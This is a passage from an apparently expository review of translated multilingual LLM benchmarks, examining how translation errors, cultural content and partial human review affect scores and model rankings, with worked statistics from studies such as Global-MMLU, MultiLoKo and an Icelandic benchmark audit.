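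When GPT-5.2 marked the answers, β_T was −0.41, so the odds of a right answer on a flagged item were about two thirds of those on a clean one. A model with an 80% chance of getting a clean item right would have a 73% chance on a flagged one, and a 50% chance would fall to 40%. The drop in percentage points is the average of these differences over all the answers.

| Marker | Drop on flagged items, all answers | Drop on flagged items, only items solved in English |
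|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4 | 7.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 4.6 | 6.2 |

With the four language models, the estimated drop is therefore roughly 6 to 8 points, or 6 to 11 when the tested model had solved the English item. The intervals are wide. GPT-5.2's runs from 3.1 to 10.6 points for all answers, and xCOMET-XXL's just touches zero. Thellmann and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole items, with all their languages and models, because answers to the same item are not independent. Faults in the English originals were associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, but the true drop could easily be zero.

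GPT-5.2 flagged translation errors behind 63% of the answers, so the implied loss across the whole test is 0.63 × 6.8, or about 4.3 points. In the published counts, the models were right 73.0% of the time in English and 58.9% in translation, a gap of 14.1 points. Translation errors would account for a little under a third of that gap.

A flagged error can be anything from an awkward phrase to a reversed meaning. In the formula used earlier, A = (1 − d)a + dc, the loss from bad translation is d(a − c). If a ruined item lowers a model's chance of agreeing with the answer key from a = 0.60 to c = 0.20, ruining about 11% of items is enough to lower the score by 4.3 points. On that assumption, most of the flagged errors did not affect the score.

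### Why the regression doesn't prove cause

Items with translation errors may be harder for other reasons. Long questions give DeepL more chances to make errors and a model more to misread, but the equation has no term for length. An obscure legal idiom might be hard for DeepL to translate and hard for a model to understand in Lithuanian, even if the model knows the idiom in English. The control for English correctness can't account for that difficulty, because it records only whether the model got the English item right. Thellmann and colleagues call their analysis correlational.

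The size of the drop is uncertain because the markers make mistakes. Even GPT-5.2 misses more than half of the errors that professionals mark, so some mistranslated items are counted as clean, which makes the drop look smaller. A marker that tends to flag anything complicated would make the drop look larger.

To show that translation errors change scores, researchers have to change the translation and run the models again. Peter and colleagues did this with MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to retranslate each question that most of the strong models had failed. They also improved the software that extracts the final number from each reply, but published results for each change separately. When the improved software scored both the old and new translations, the new ones raised the scores of eleven models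 by 7.2 to 10.0 points in French and 4.8 to 9.6 points in Telugu.

Not all of that is due to translation. Peter and colleagues also reworded 22 ambiguous or faulty English questions, which raised the English scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Subtracting each model's English gain leaves gains of 4.8 to 8.0 points in French and 4.0 to 8.0 in Telugu.

The way they chose questions also inflates the estimate. They looked for items that models failed and kept revising them until models could solve them, so some of the gain would have appeared even if the old translations had been accurate. This method also missed errors that didn't make models fail. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models inferred the intended day, and the researchers found the error only by reading the problem themselves.

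Still, once the text was corrected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 91.2% to 100% in French and GPT-5 from 93.2% to 99.6% in Telugu. Since these models could then solve nearly every problem, they cannot have lacked the maths or the language. Errors in the test, including faulty human translations, had caused most of their apparent language gap.

### Whether rankings change

People often use a translated benchmark only to choose between models, and errors that lower every model's score equally don't affect that choice. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that translation errors lower models' scores roughly equally. They used their fitted equation to predict each model's score with T set to 0, as if every translation were clean, and compared the new ranking with the original. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.999 for each of the three markers they tried.

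However, the equation almost guarantees this result. It has a single β_T, so it assumes that an error lowers every model's odds by the same factor, and the models answered nearly the same items. Removing the errors therefore has to lift them all by similar amounts. With GPT-5.2 as the marker, the predicted gains run from 1.95 points for Gemma to 2.45 for Phi. Two models could change places only if they were already within half a point of each other. To find out whether errors hurt some models more than others, the equation would need a separate coefficient for each model m:

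Pr(y = 1) = σ(β_T,m T + β_S S + β_EN y_EN + C)

Thellmann and colleagues describe the ranking analysis as exploratory, and the results in their appendix also don't match the main text. Setting T to 0 should recover roughly the 4.3 points that they calculate in the main text, but the predicted gains with GPT-5.2's marks are only about half that. The intervals for these gains also include zero, while the interval for the drop on flagged items does not. One fitted model with a single error coefficient can't produce both results, because the gain is positive exactly when the coefficient is negative. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the analysis. Across the three markers, the predicted gains range from 1.1 to 4.6 points, which is a fairer summary of the overall loss than 4.3 alone.

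The repaired maths test offers evidence on rankings that doesn't depend on this assumption. In Telugu, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the original questions and was joint fourth on the repaired ones. The other ten models stayed in the same order, apart from one new tie. In French, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from joint eighth to joint second. Each of these moves involves only a few questions, since three problems are worth 1.2 points on this test. Peter and colleagues also ran each model only once. Large differences between models remained after the repairs. For example, GPT-5 Nano and Gemma 3 12B were the bottom two in Telugu on both versions.

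Part of the unevenness is a ceiling effect, since a model at 93.6% can't gain 9 points. Other cases have more to do with how a model learned the language. For example, the base and chat versions of Poro 34B ranked in one order on DeepL's Finnish translation and in the opposite order on the human translation. Rankings are least trustworthy when models have similar scores but learned the language differently.

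Reversed labels in a detection test bring detectors' scores closer together without changing their expected order. By the formula for copied labels, the gap between two detectors shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With a tenth of the labels reversed, detectors that are right 90% and 80% of the time score 82% and 74%. Telling them apart therefore requires a test with more items.

### Carrying the estimates over to hallucination tests

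The regression left out EU20's TruthfulQA items because Thellmann and colleagues couldn't reliably tell from the stored results which answers were right. No comparable estimate exists for a hallucination benchmark. The nearest evidence is from Calvo Figueras and colleagues, who compared two translations of TruthfulQA and found average scores a point or less apart. That difference is well below 4.3 points, but it would not reveal errors common to both translations.

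Translation errors could do less or more damage to short factual questions such as SimpleQA's than to MMLU items. The questions are much shorter than MMLU items, which averaged about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the sample that professionals annotated for Thellmann and colleagues, so there is less text to mistranslate. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model that sees "Juan Alguacil" listed with three real painters who don't fit the description can still choose correctly by elimination. A model can't do this with a free-text question, and its reply has to match whatever the translator put in the answer key.

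The same loss looks larger when reported as an error rate. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and 10% falsely. If translation errors make another 4% of its answers appear false, its hallucination rate rises from 10% to 14%, a 40% relative increase. Some mistranslated questions will instead make a model decline to answer, which lowers accuracy without adding hallucinations. The regression recorded only whether answers were right or wrong, so it can't show how much of the loss would come from false answers and how much from declined ones.

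## Whether a translated test measures the same knowledge

An accurately translated question can still be unsuitable for speakers of the language, as with TruthfulQA's question about what it is illegal to do to a flag in the US. A model that answers "burn it" in Basque is wrong, but the mistake doesn't show how well it handles the Basque language or Spanish law.

A translation can be accurate and still have this problem. *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) describes a version of TruthfulQA that GPT-4 translated into eight languages. Three native speakers voted on each translation, and 96.4% won at least two votes. A correct Thai version of the flag question would presumably have won all three votes.

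A new American law against flag burning could also make the flag question's reference answers false in every language. Calvo Figueras and colleagues classify the question as both US-centred and time-dependent.

### How much of MMLU depends on culture

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of MMLU, a widely translated test, depends on knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. About 200 annotators read 2,850 of its questions in English, 50 from each of its 57 subjects. At least three annotators judged whether answering each question correctly required any of these three kinds of knowledge. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them chose the same kind, and as culturally agnostic, or neutral, if not.

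Of the sampled questions, 792 (28%) were sensitive. Most of these required regional knowledge, and when annotators named a single region, it was North America 64.5% of the time and Europe 20.4%. Sensitive questions made up 68% of the humanities sample but about 3% of the science and maths sample. The sample included 50 questions from every subject, but subjects in the full MMLU vary widely in size, so the share of sensitive questions in the full test could be higher or lower than 28%.

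Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions and checked how the order changed on each subset. Averaged over the languages, 3.4 models changed rank on the neutral questions, moving 3.7 places in total, while 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions, moving 7.3 places in total. They conclude that culturally sensitive content distorts rankings and recommend reporting the two subsets separately.

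Much of that difference could come from the sizes of the subsets. Let S be a model's overall score, s its score on the 792 sensitive questions and a its score on the 2,058 neutral ones. Then

S = (792s + 2,058a) / 2,850

which rearranges to

s − S = −2.6 × (a − S)

A model's score on the sensitive questions is therefore always 2.6 times as far from its overall score as its score on the neutral ones is. This would be true even if the annotators had assigned the labels at random, so models' rankings would tend to change more on the smaller subset anyway.

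The subsets also differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions, while science and maths make up 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is better at history than at physics would do better on the sensitive questions without knowing more about any particular culture.

### Questions that become harder or easier

Model rankings can stay the same even if individual questions change a great deal. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, examined translated questions one at a time with a statistical method that exam designers use. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

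P = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and σ turns the difference into a probability. They gave 400 Global-MMLU questions in seven languages to 103 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language.

Every question might be harder in Swahili because the models know less Swahili. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages and used them to put all the languages on a common scale. They then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English by more than the language alone would explain.

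On average, 31.8% of the tested questions had changed in difficulty, and in Swahili 69% had. If the questions used for the scale were truly stable, the average amounts to about a quarter of all the questions. Difficulty was more consistent in science and medicine than in other subjects, as expected if cultural content is partly responsible. But the same analysis flagged 48.3% of the tested questions in MGSM, and school maths problems depend very little on culture. Translation errors are a likely cause there, since Peter and colleagues found many in MGSM.

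A translated question can work differently from the original even when its content is familiar to speakers of the new language, so someone has to read the question to find out why. These results come from fairly small models, and different questions might be hard for larger ones.

### The universal questions in TruthfulQA

When Aula-Blasco and colleagues built VeritasQA, they sorted TruthfulQA's 817 questions into 288 universal ones, such as the one about chameleons, and 529 that depend on a place or time, such as the one about the flag. Calvo Figueras and colleagues applied this split to their six instruction-tuned models and found that all six were substantially more truthful on the universal questions in every language, with some scoring close to 90%.

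The overall results give a rough idea of the gap. Gemma 2 27B, the most truthful model, scored 84.0% on the whole test in English. If it was right on 90% of the universal questions, it must have been right on about 81% of the rest, because

(817 × 0.840 − 288 × 0.90) / 529 ≈ 0.81

The gap also appears in English, so translating American questions for people elsewhere can't be the whole cause. Models may have seen more corrections of well-known myths about animals and the human body than of misunderstandings about the law. Some reference answers are also outdated, so the scorer may mark the current answer wrong. The 529 questions include both American topics and facts that change, so the split doesn't show which of these is harder for the models.

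Calvo Figueras and colleagues want future benchmarks to include both kinds, with questions for each region and regular updates.

### Local questions in 31 languages

The most direct way to find out what a translated test misses is to compare it with local questions of the same kind. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) did this in *MultiLoKo* for 31 languages, including English. They took passages from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and had annotators rate each topic on a scale from local, such as a singer unknown abroad, to global, such as YouTube. They dropped the global topics, and native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language, each with one short answer. Two other people answered every question, and Hupkes and Bogoychev discarded any question where the answers disagreed or either person thought the reference answer was wrong.

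Professional translators and Google Translate then each translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. This separates two effects that most studies mix. Comparing the local questions with the human translations shows the effect of changing the content, while comparing the human translations with Google's shows the effect of machine translation. Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models on half of the questions, 250 per language, and scored the answers by exact match.

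In some languages, scores depended heavily on whether the questions were local or translated. The gap reached 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other for GPT-4o, and 21 and 15 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Averaged over all the models, the gap in one language was almost 15 points. With 250 questions and scores around 34%, chance could easily produce an 8-point gap between two equally hard sets, but not a 20-point one.

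Part of these gaps must come from how hard the local authors made their questions. Models averaged their second-highest local score in Tagalog, although they have far less text to learn from in it than in most of the other languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were less complex. A 20-point gap is therefore good evidence that the two sets measure different things, but not that models know 20 points less about the country concerned.

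The gaps nearly cancelled out across languages. For each of the three best models, the average difference was less than one point, and the ranking of the 11 models didn't change. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions may be adequate for comparing models on average, but not for deciding which languages need more work.

Machine translation lowered every model's average score, by between 0.4 and 5.8 points. Llama 3.1 405B fell most, from about 34% to 28%. The order of the models hardly changed, apart from three swaps between neighbours with similar scores. This result is probably the best guide to how machine translation would affect a test like SimpleQA, because both tests ask for a short fact in the model's own words. The loss was much larger than the one-point differences on TruthfulQA. Exact match may explain part of that, since it marks a correct answer wrong if a name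 in the answer key is badly translated. Google also translated the text sentence by sentence, whereas Claude was given each TruthfulQA question together with its answers.

### Translated MMLU against native tests

As in the comparison with Chatbot Arena votes, two tests may rank models alike only because both reflect general ability. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Gold vs. Translation*, a separate study from their regression on translation errors. They ran 29 models on native tests in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish, and on DeepL translations of MMLU in the same languages. Six sources of native questions gave seven pairings, because INCLUDE has both an Estonian and a Lithuanian part.

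They first compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at the models two at a time. With 29 models there are 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 pairs. If both tests put the same model ahead, the pair is concordant, and if they disagree, it is discordant. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / 406

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Thellmann and colleagues used the tau-b version, which adjusts for ties. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means that the tests order about 22 of the 406 pairs differently, and a tau of 0.51 means about 99.

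The models ranged from 360 million to 123 billion parameters, and a very large model will beat a tiny one on almost any test. So the researchers also asked whether the translated score helps to predict the native score once they know a model's size and its skill in the language. They measured language skill with Belebele, the reading comprehension test, and fitted two equations for each pairing:

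native score = β₀ + β₁ log(size) + β₂ Belebele

native score = β₀ + β₁ log(size) + β₂ Belebele + β₃ translated MMLU

For the Swedish exams, the first equation accounts for 85.6% of the variation in the models' native scores, and the second accounts for 98.4%. Translated MMLU therefore explains 89% of the variation that size and reading skill leave unexplained (12.8 of 14.4 percentage points). The table gives this share, calculated from the published results, for every pairing.

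| Native test | Culturally sensitive questions | Kendall's tau-b | Share of remaining variation explained by translated MMLU | Evidence of added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams (Skolprov) | 14% | 0.89 | 89% | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 45% | 0.88 | 53% | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian | 69% | 0.87 | 69% | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz (NRK) | 86% | 0.85 | 62% | Robust |
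| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 95% | 0.82 | 18% | Marginal |
| INCLUDE, Estonian | 17% | 0.72 | 32% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 98% | 0.51 | 5% | Null |

An improvement counted as robust if it was statistically significant, the interval for β₃ excluded zero, and the result held after removing any one of the 17 model families. The Danish result was no longer significant without the models from Cohere, Llama or Qwen. The Estonian result on INCLUDE, which has only 224 questions in that language, was no longer significant without Qwen. SwedishFacts showed no significant improvement in any version of this analysis.

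Thellmann and colleagues interpret the results to mean that translated MMLU works best where a native test covers similar subjects, and less well as the native questions become more local. The Swedish exams fit this well, since most of their questions concern medicine, maths or physics. The Norwegian quiz fits less well, because it asks about Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs, yet translated MMLU still predicts the results accurately. A high share of culturally sensitive questions is therefore not enough to make a translated test useless.

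Although translated MMLU and the Swedish exams agreed closely over 29 models, they differed near the top. Their top fives contained the same models, but their top threes shared only one. A developer who used the translated test to pick the best model could easily have picked the wrong one.

The study also allows a fairer check of Global-MMLU's labels, because it compares equal numbers of culturally sensitive and neutral questions from MMLU. In English and the five other languages, Kendall's tau between the model rankings on the two subsets was 0.91 to 0.94, so the subsets disagreed on only about 12 to 18 of the 406 pairs of models. Including very small models raises this agreement, and culture may still affect the order of models with similar scores. But the result gives little support to the idea that MMLU's American content badly distorts its rankings. The comparison doesn't test whether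 MMLU scores predict what models know about Sweden.

### Why SwedishFacts is different

SwedishFacts is the closest of these tests to a hallucination benchmark, because models have to produce a fact instead of choosing an option. Two student assistants wrote the questions (Kunz, 2025, *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*). Most are about guests on a popular summer radio programme, and the rest are about sports events. One question is which brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in a Swedish cycling race (Husqvarna). SwedishFacts is the only open-ended test among the seven pairings, so its poor match with translated MMLU could come from its Swedish content, its format or both.

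Kunz's results give some support to the content explanation. EuroLLM 9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text both gave the reference answer to about 23% of the Swedish questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B, about three times their size, did so for 25%. Compared with the original Llama, the AI Sweden model gained 134 correct answers and lost 92. All of these models were given the same open-ended questions, so the format can't explain why small models with more Swedish training did so well. But Kunz didn't test them on translated MMLU, where the extra Swedish training might also have helped.

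Scores in this format are low, which leaves less room to tell models apart. The best model in Kunz's tests gave the reference answer only a quarter of the time. Under exact match, no model scored above 0.15% in Swedish, because models tend to wrap the answer in a sentence. Kunz therefore relied on recall, which checks whether the reference answer appears in the reply. But recall gives credit for a right answer even when false statements surround it, so a ranking based on recall partly reflects how much each model writes. For example, when asked for Sven-Göran Eriksson's occupation, Llama 3 8B got credit for replying that he was a football coach, although it then listed teams he had never managed, including the German national team.

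Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. In MultiLoKo, the local and translated questions are both open-ended, and the models ranked in the same order on both. This suggests that format may cause much of the trouble with SwedishFacts. But MultiLoKo's rankings average over many languages, so a model's unusually good results in Swedish and bad results in Thai can cancel out and leave its rank unchanged. Within a single language, local content can reverse the order of two models even when the format stays the same, as it did for o1-preview and Doubao-pro-32k on Chinese SimpleQA.

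Local content is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has measured how much it contributes. Running the same models on SwedishFacts and a Swedish translation of SimpleQA would help measure this, because both tests ask for short free-text answers. Researchers could also turn the SwedishFacts questions into multiple-choice items and check whether the results match MMLU more closely.

Translated MMLU may still have some value as a predictor here, despite the null result. The estimate for β₃ was 0.14, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.33. When Thellmann and colleagues also controlled for each model's English MMLU score, the estimate rose to 0.25 and its interval no longer included zero, though the main significance test still gave p = 0.09. With only 29 models, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

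### Missing knowledge or weak language skills

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) that popular multilingual benchmarks, both native and translated, mostly measure factual recall and mathematical reasoning, and very little language ability. They compared three leading open models, each with and without extended reasoning. Across these six variants, scores on INCLUDE had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with scores on MMLU-Pro, an English knowledge test. Scores on a translated maths competition had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on an English one.

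They also read through the mistakes that one model, Qwen3 235B, made in 11 languages. On INCLUDE, most were factual errors, and the share was above 96% in both Bengali and Chinese. In most cases the model interpreted the question correctly but gave the wrong fact. It also usually reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question.

One proposed alternative is to have a model translate an English passage into another language and back, then have an AI judge compare the two English texts. Scores on this round-trip test correlated at 0.94 with users' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The correlation was −0.26 for INCLUDE and −0.09 for the translated maths test.

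With only six model variants, the negative correlations are very weak evidence. A standard approximation gives an interval of roughly −0.9 to 0.7 for INCLUDE, so the true relationship could be strongly positive. The variants are also three pairs of closely related models, so they are not independent. The strong correlations with English tests are more convincing, partly because Thellmann and colleagues found something similar with 29 models, which translated MMLU and the Lithuanian part of INCLUDE ranked in almost the same order.

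A factuality benchmark is meant to measure knowledge, so if a model understands a Thai question and answers it with a false date, the test should count that error. The criticism that the benchmark measures knowledge matters more when someone treats a low Thai score as proof that the model's Thai is poor.

A model may also know a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another, so a count of factual errors does not cleanly separate knowledge from language. Hupkes and Bogoychev asked models the same local questions in the original language and in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B scored about 6 points higher in the original language, even though models usually do better in English. Of the questions each model got right in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46% right in both.

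An error that looks like missing knowledge may be a failure to retrieve something the model can state correctly in another language. A native test in a single language can't distinguish the two, so researchers need to ask the same question in both languages, using an accurate translation.

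## What a partial human review can and cannot show

In a partial human review, people check only some of the items. They can read a random sample to estimate how many items in the whole set are faulty, or they can correct as many items as they have time for. Estimating the number of faulty items doesn't fix them, and correcting a few hundred items may provide no information about the thousands of others.

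### Estimating the error rate

Suppose reviewers read 100 random items and find 5 faulty. The best estimate for the whole set is 5%, but another 100 items might have included 3 or 8 faulty ones. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If reviewers read 400 items and found 20 faulty, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 8%.

A clean sample doesn't prove that the set is clean. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n random items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

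(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen items, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty items is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 items with no errors, up to 3% of the set could still be faulty. In a translation of TruthfulQA, that would be about 25 questions, more than the 18 that GPT-5 got wrong on the Filipino version. Lowering the limit to 0.5% would require 600 items with no errors.

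The size of the benchmark hardly matters here, because 100 random items are about as informative for a set of a million as for a set of 5,000. Reviewers' own mistakes matter more. If they notice 90% of the faults and wrongly flag 2% of the sound items, a set with 5% faulty items will appear to have

0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 6.4%

and almost a third of the flagged items will be fine.

A benchmark in several languages needs a separate random sample from each (stratified sampling). If reviewers draw 100 items at random from ten languages, only about ten will be in Thai. Even if all ten are sound, as many as 26% of the Thai items could be faulty. Reviewing 100 items in every language lowers that limit to 3% if all are sound, but costs ten times as much. If the budget is too small for that, it makes sense to review more items in the languages where translation is likely to be worst, and to weight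 each language by its number of items when calculating an overall rate.

### Correcting part of the set

Let e be the share of items that are faulty and r the share of items that reviewers read, chosen at random. If reviewers find and repair a share k of the faults in front of them, the share of faulty items afterwards is

e(1 − rk)

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, and reviewers check a random fifth of the benchmark and catch 90% of the faults there. The share still faulty after repairs is 0.20 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.164, or 16.4%. In a benchmark of 5,000 questions, the reviewers would read 1,000, of which about 200 would be faulty, and repair about 180. About 820 of the original 1,000 faulty questions would remain.

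The share of reviewed items that people changed is also an estimate of the share of unread items that need changing, though developers don't always report it that way. If reviewers changed 180 of 1,000 randomly chosen items, then probably at least 18% of the 4,000 unread items need changing too. Readers can make this estimate only if they know how many items people reviewed, how many they changed and how the developers chose which items to review.

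Reviewers can remove more faults by starting with the riskiest items, which automatic error marking can help find. If the riskiest fifth contained half of all the faults, reviewing it would leave 0.20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 11% of the set faulty, instead of the 16.4% left by reviewing a random fifth. But the reviewed items would no longer represent the rest, because half of them would be faulty, compared with 12.5% of the unread items. To estimate the second figure, reviewers would need to check a random sample of the unread items.

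For the South Asian suite, native speakers reviewed the items that still failed the automatic checks and a random sample of those that had passed. They changed more than half of the failed items and rejected more than a quarter of the sample. If they had reviewed only the failed items, the developers could easily have assumed that the rest were sound.

### Four reviews compared

*Recovered in Translation* states that people corrected only about 20% of the machine-translated text in Global-MMLU. The figures from Singh and colleagues, who made the benchmark, imply a much smaller share. They report that reviewers made 7,565 edits, or 36.9% of the samples reviewed. Those edits amount to 3.6% of all the items in the 15 languages they belong to. Global-MMLU has 14,042 questions in each of 41 languages besides English. Of the other 26 languages, 16 are pure Google Translate output and ten come from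 MMMLU, a translation that OpenAI commissioned from professionals.

The 20% probably refers to the subset of 2,850 questions that annotators labelled for cultural content, since 2,850 is 20% of 14,042. The translation reviewers seem to have worked within the same subset, but they did not read all of it or change everything they read.

Reviewers changed about a third or more of the samples they read, even by the slightly different figures in an appendix, which reports 37% of the samples fully reviewed and 12.3% edited. A similar share of the unreviewed Google translations in those languages might need some change, though many of the edits may only have improved the style. The edit rates can't be used to rank the languages by translation quality. Paid professionals edited 38.5% of the samples in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, while volunteers edited 17.7% in 11 other languages, but Singh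 and colleagues warn that the professionals had more time and resources.

The label "Community Translated" can also mislead, because Singh and colleagues applied it to any language with at least 50 human-translated samples, or 0.4% of the questions. Global-MMLU Lite, which has 400 questions per language, is the version that people translated or edited throughout.

MuBench, a collection of popular benchmarks in 61 languages, has 3.9 million samples. Human experts evaluated 30,000 of them, in 15 languages. *Recovered in Translation* raises concerns about the quality of the rest. The main problem is that the experts reviewed no samples in the other 46 languages. The low percentage reviewed, 0.8%, matters less, because 30,000 samples divided equally would be 2,000 per language, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about one point if the experts read random items. MuBench also combines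 tests whose translations fail in different ways, such as WinoGrande and MMLU, so an acceptable average for one language could hide a badly translated test.

The GPT-4 translation of TruthfulQA in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* had a much fuller review, in which three native speakers voted on every translation. A majority approved 96.4% of the translations, and the developers then corrected the errors, so the released version should be better than that figure suggests. The faults most likely to remain are those that two or more reviewers overlooked.

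How many faults a two-of-three vote catches depends on how visible they are. Suppose each reviewer independently spots an obvious fault 80% of the time. At least two of the three will then spot it 90% of the time, which is better than a single reader. But if each spots a subtle fault only 40% of the time, two or more will spot it only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reader. Rechecking every item that even one reviewer objected to would catch 78% of the subtle faults, but would also mean rereading more sound items. That extra work is probably worthwhile for reference answers that have changed meaning but still read well.

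The 96.4% is also an average over eight languages, and it would be the same if seven languages had 98% and the eighth had 85%. This matters because GPT-4 gave truthful and informative answers to 56.5% of the Thai questions and to at least 67.9% in every other language. The Thai translations may have been as good as the others, but the average can't show whether they were.

Alansari and colleagues read through and edited by hand their whole Arabic TruthfulQA, which GPT-4o had translated, and kept 772 of the 817 questions. Because they read every item, r is 1 and the share of items still faulty is e(1 − k). A set that began with 20% faulty items would end with 2% if the readers caught 90% of them. This is the best of the four reviews for anyone who wants to use the test. But it doesn't provide an error rate, because they don't report how many translations they changed or any second reading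 of the edited text.

Removing questions also changes the test. If a model scored 70% on all 817 English questions but 50% on the 45 removed from the Arabic version, its English score on the remaining 772 would be 71.2%. Comparing the full English set with the shorter Arabic one would understate any drop in Arabic by 1.2 points. Alansari and colleagues avoided this by using the same 772 questions in both languages.

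### The Icelandic audit

Outsiders can review a benchmark after its release, as Ingimundarson and colleagues did for 12 Icelandic ones. Their three annotators, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, read a random tenth of each benchmark, up to 250 items. They left out two benchmarks that some of them had helped to make. The table gives the results for the machine-translated and machine-written sets. Two of these are versions of the ARC science questions, one used by the European leaderboard EuroEval and the other by the Icelandic company Miðeind.

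| Benchmark | Items sampled | Items in the file | Rated valid | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 250 | 9,368 | none | 0.22 |
| MMLU | 28 | 277 | under 10% | 0.31 |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | 112 | 1,116 | 20% | 0.39 |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | 112 | 1,119 | 55% | 0.61 |
| MultiWikiQA | 250 | 5,004 | under half | 0.71 |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected if they had handed out the same labels at random:

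α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two sets with the worst ratings also have the lowest agreement, which looks like a reason to distrust the ratings.

No annotator rated any HellaSwag item valid, so they disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed. Alpha does not count their agreement that nothing was valid, because it measures agreement only against the labels they used, so the low alpha does little to weaken that finding. By the 3/n rule, at most about 1.2% of the whole file would pass their standard. However, the low alpha makes the split between flawed and severely flawed items unreliable, and that split affects scores.

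The MMLU result is weaker because the sample had only 28 items. A share under 10% means each annotator accepted about two on average, and 2 out of 28 has an interval of about 2% to 23%. The interval for alpha runs from 0.01 to 0.62, so the annotators might have agreed fairly well or hardly at all. The sample also came from a file of 277 items, far fewer than the 14,042 in MMLU's test set. The sample is good evidence that most of that file is flawed, but not that nine tenths of it is. Sampling a tenth of every benchmark gave the smallest sets the least precise estimates. Sampling a fixed number of items from each would have worked better.

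Some faults could be found without a human reader. One question in the published file of EuroEval's ARC consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. EuroEval's software screens out very repetitive items before testing a model, but anyone else who downloads the file will still get this question.

An earlier review missed other flaws because it rated only fluency. A language model wrote MultiWikiQA's questions from Wikipedia articles, and crowd workers gave 150 of the Icelandic ones an average fluency rating of about 2.68 out of 3. Their instructions were to judge fluency even if a question was unanswerable. Ingimundarson and colleagues found that one question, written from an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, was about which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. The stored answer names Salvör's parents, but the article doesn't mention a Sigurjón. The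 question could be perfectly fluent and still be useless for testing a model's truthfulness. A similar Icelandic set, whose questions people had verified and corrected, did much better in the audit, although it still had some wrong answers.

A description of how a benchmark was made can't replace a review either. Belebele, for example, was supposedly translated by humans but contains the turkey error. Ingimundarson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks too large to read in full need systematic checks, even if only on stratified random samples.

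### Defects in a professional translation

Even professional translations can contain major defects. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) audited part of MMMLU, OpenAI's professional translation of MMLU, in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, a study of how well models judge their own answers. They checked 24 items in each of six languages, 144 in all, and found major defects in 38. In 23 of these, the answer options no longer matched those in the source.

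Reviewers found major defects in 36 of the 120 translated items, or 30%, with an interval of about 23% to 39%. Chinese and Hindi had the most, with 10 of 24 items each. Only 2 of the 24 English items had major defects, and both involved doubtful answer keys in the original test. Each item had a single reviewer, who was also an author of the study, so we can't tell how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

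The reviewers may simply have been comparing the wrong questions. MMMLU has no item numbers shared between languages, so Yeom and colleagues matched questions by their row position within each subject. If the Hindi file lacked one row, every later Hindi question in that subject would be paired with the wrong English one, and none of the options would match.

They had largely guarded against misaligned rows before drawing the sample. They removed 238 of the 14,042 rows, including all of high school world history, where the translations didn't line up with the English, and every row whose correct letter differed from the English one in any language. Two unrelated questions with four options share a correct letter about a quarter of the time, so the letter filter should miss roughly one misaligned row for every three it removes. Even if it had caught all 238, only about 80 misaligned rows would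 remain among 13,804, or 0.6%. A sample of 144 would contain about one, so misaligned rows can't explain 38 major defects, though they could spoil the results of someone who skips the filter.

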